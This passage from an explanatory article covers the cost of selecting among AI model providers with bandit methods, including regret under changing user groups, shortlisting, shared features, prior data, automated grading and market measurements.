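The buyer's needs can also change. Xu (2026), in *Bandit Learning in General Open Multi-agent Systems*, studies a group whose members come and go. In each round, the group chooses one option for everyone, and each member may value it differently. The "agents" here are the users, not the parties for hire. For example, a company's departments might share a single model provider, and a new department could change which provider is best overall.

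Xu proves that the unavoidable regret grows in proportion to the total error in the group's beliefs about newcomers when they arrive. If 100 newcomers each arrive with an error of 0.1, the total error is 10. Uncertainty on arrival then adds at most 20 to the regret, and in the worst case no method can keep the regret below 5. Learning after they arrive adds further regret.

In the worst case, successive groups have nothing in common and the buyer has to start learning again each time. Splitting 100,000 rounds into ten such unrelated periods multiplies the usual √T loss by √10, or about 3.2. If newcomers become too few to change the best choice, the loss eventually stops growing. Xu's results are theoretical and don't cover turnover among sellers, but a buyer that serves many clients would face both kinds of change.

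### What makes the bill smaller

The simplest way to save money is to explore fewer agents. With four models instead of 100, reaching the accuracy in the opening calculation takes about 1,340 trials per model, or 5,350 in all, and costs less than 3% of the original bill. Published benchmarks may be good enough to produce such a shortlist, even if they can't identify the best model. Accepting an error of ten percentage points instead of five cuts the number of trials by another three quarters.

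Shared features help when questions come in many kinds, because the buyer can learn something about similar questions from each answer. ParetoBandit describes each request by 26 numbers and learns 26 weights per model, however many kinds of request there are. *Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits Under Unstructured Context Evolution* (Poon, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same basic method, without earlier data, to conversations in which each answer changes the next question in ways the buyer can't predict. In both systems the models are passive, and the truthful auctions that use features have much weaker guarantees.

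In Xu's model, if members with similar features value the options in similar ways, the group can also apply what it learned from departed members to newcomers. This helps only if the features predict how members value the options, and the guarantee weakens as the number of relevant features grows.

Earlier data can also replace trials. ParetoBandit started with graded answers from all three models to 8,374 questions, about 25,000 answers in total. This saves money only for a buyer that already has such records.

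Automatic grading matters most when the answers are cheap. Rontogiannis and colleagues recommend their platform for recurring, high-volume tasks with a reliable check, such as code that comes with tests. Taberner-Miller used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, as the judge. At an assumed tenth of a cent per answer, a judge could grade 198,000 answers for $198. That is less than the $49,500 for human checks, but over 30 times what the answers from Llama-3.1-8B would cost.

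A buyer could also ask providers to share the cost of trials. Rontogiannis and colleagues suggest this because the winning provider benefits from them. Paying less for trials would also discourage providers that join only for the trial, but it might keep out a good newcomer that can't afford to work at a loss.

### What a working market would have to measure

The most useful figure would be the number of similar jobs a buyer has between important changes. Suppose a buyer has four shortlisted models and ten kinds of question, and an important change happens every 60 days. At 5,000 jobs a day, the buyer has 300,000 jobs in which to recover the cost of a trial, and explore-then-commit would use about 5% of them for exploration. At 100 jobs a day, the share would be 19%. A market operator could calculate this figure from its traffic records and a log of changes in prices and models.

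Estimating the exploration bill would also require knowing how much the providers differ in quality, because exploration costs most when the differences are large enough to matter but too small to detect quickly. The market could measure these differences without any influence from the bids by sending a small, fixed share of jobs to providers at random.

True costs are harder to observe because list prices include an unknown margin, and the 25% used here was only an assumption. With audited computing costs from a few providers, the operator could measure how much it overpays them under a cap and check whether they bid above cost in an auction. It could then randomly assign comparable jobs to the auction or to list prices and compare the full cost per correct answer, including forced trials and grading.
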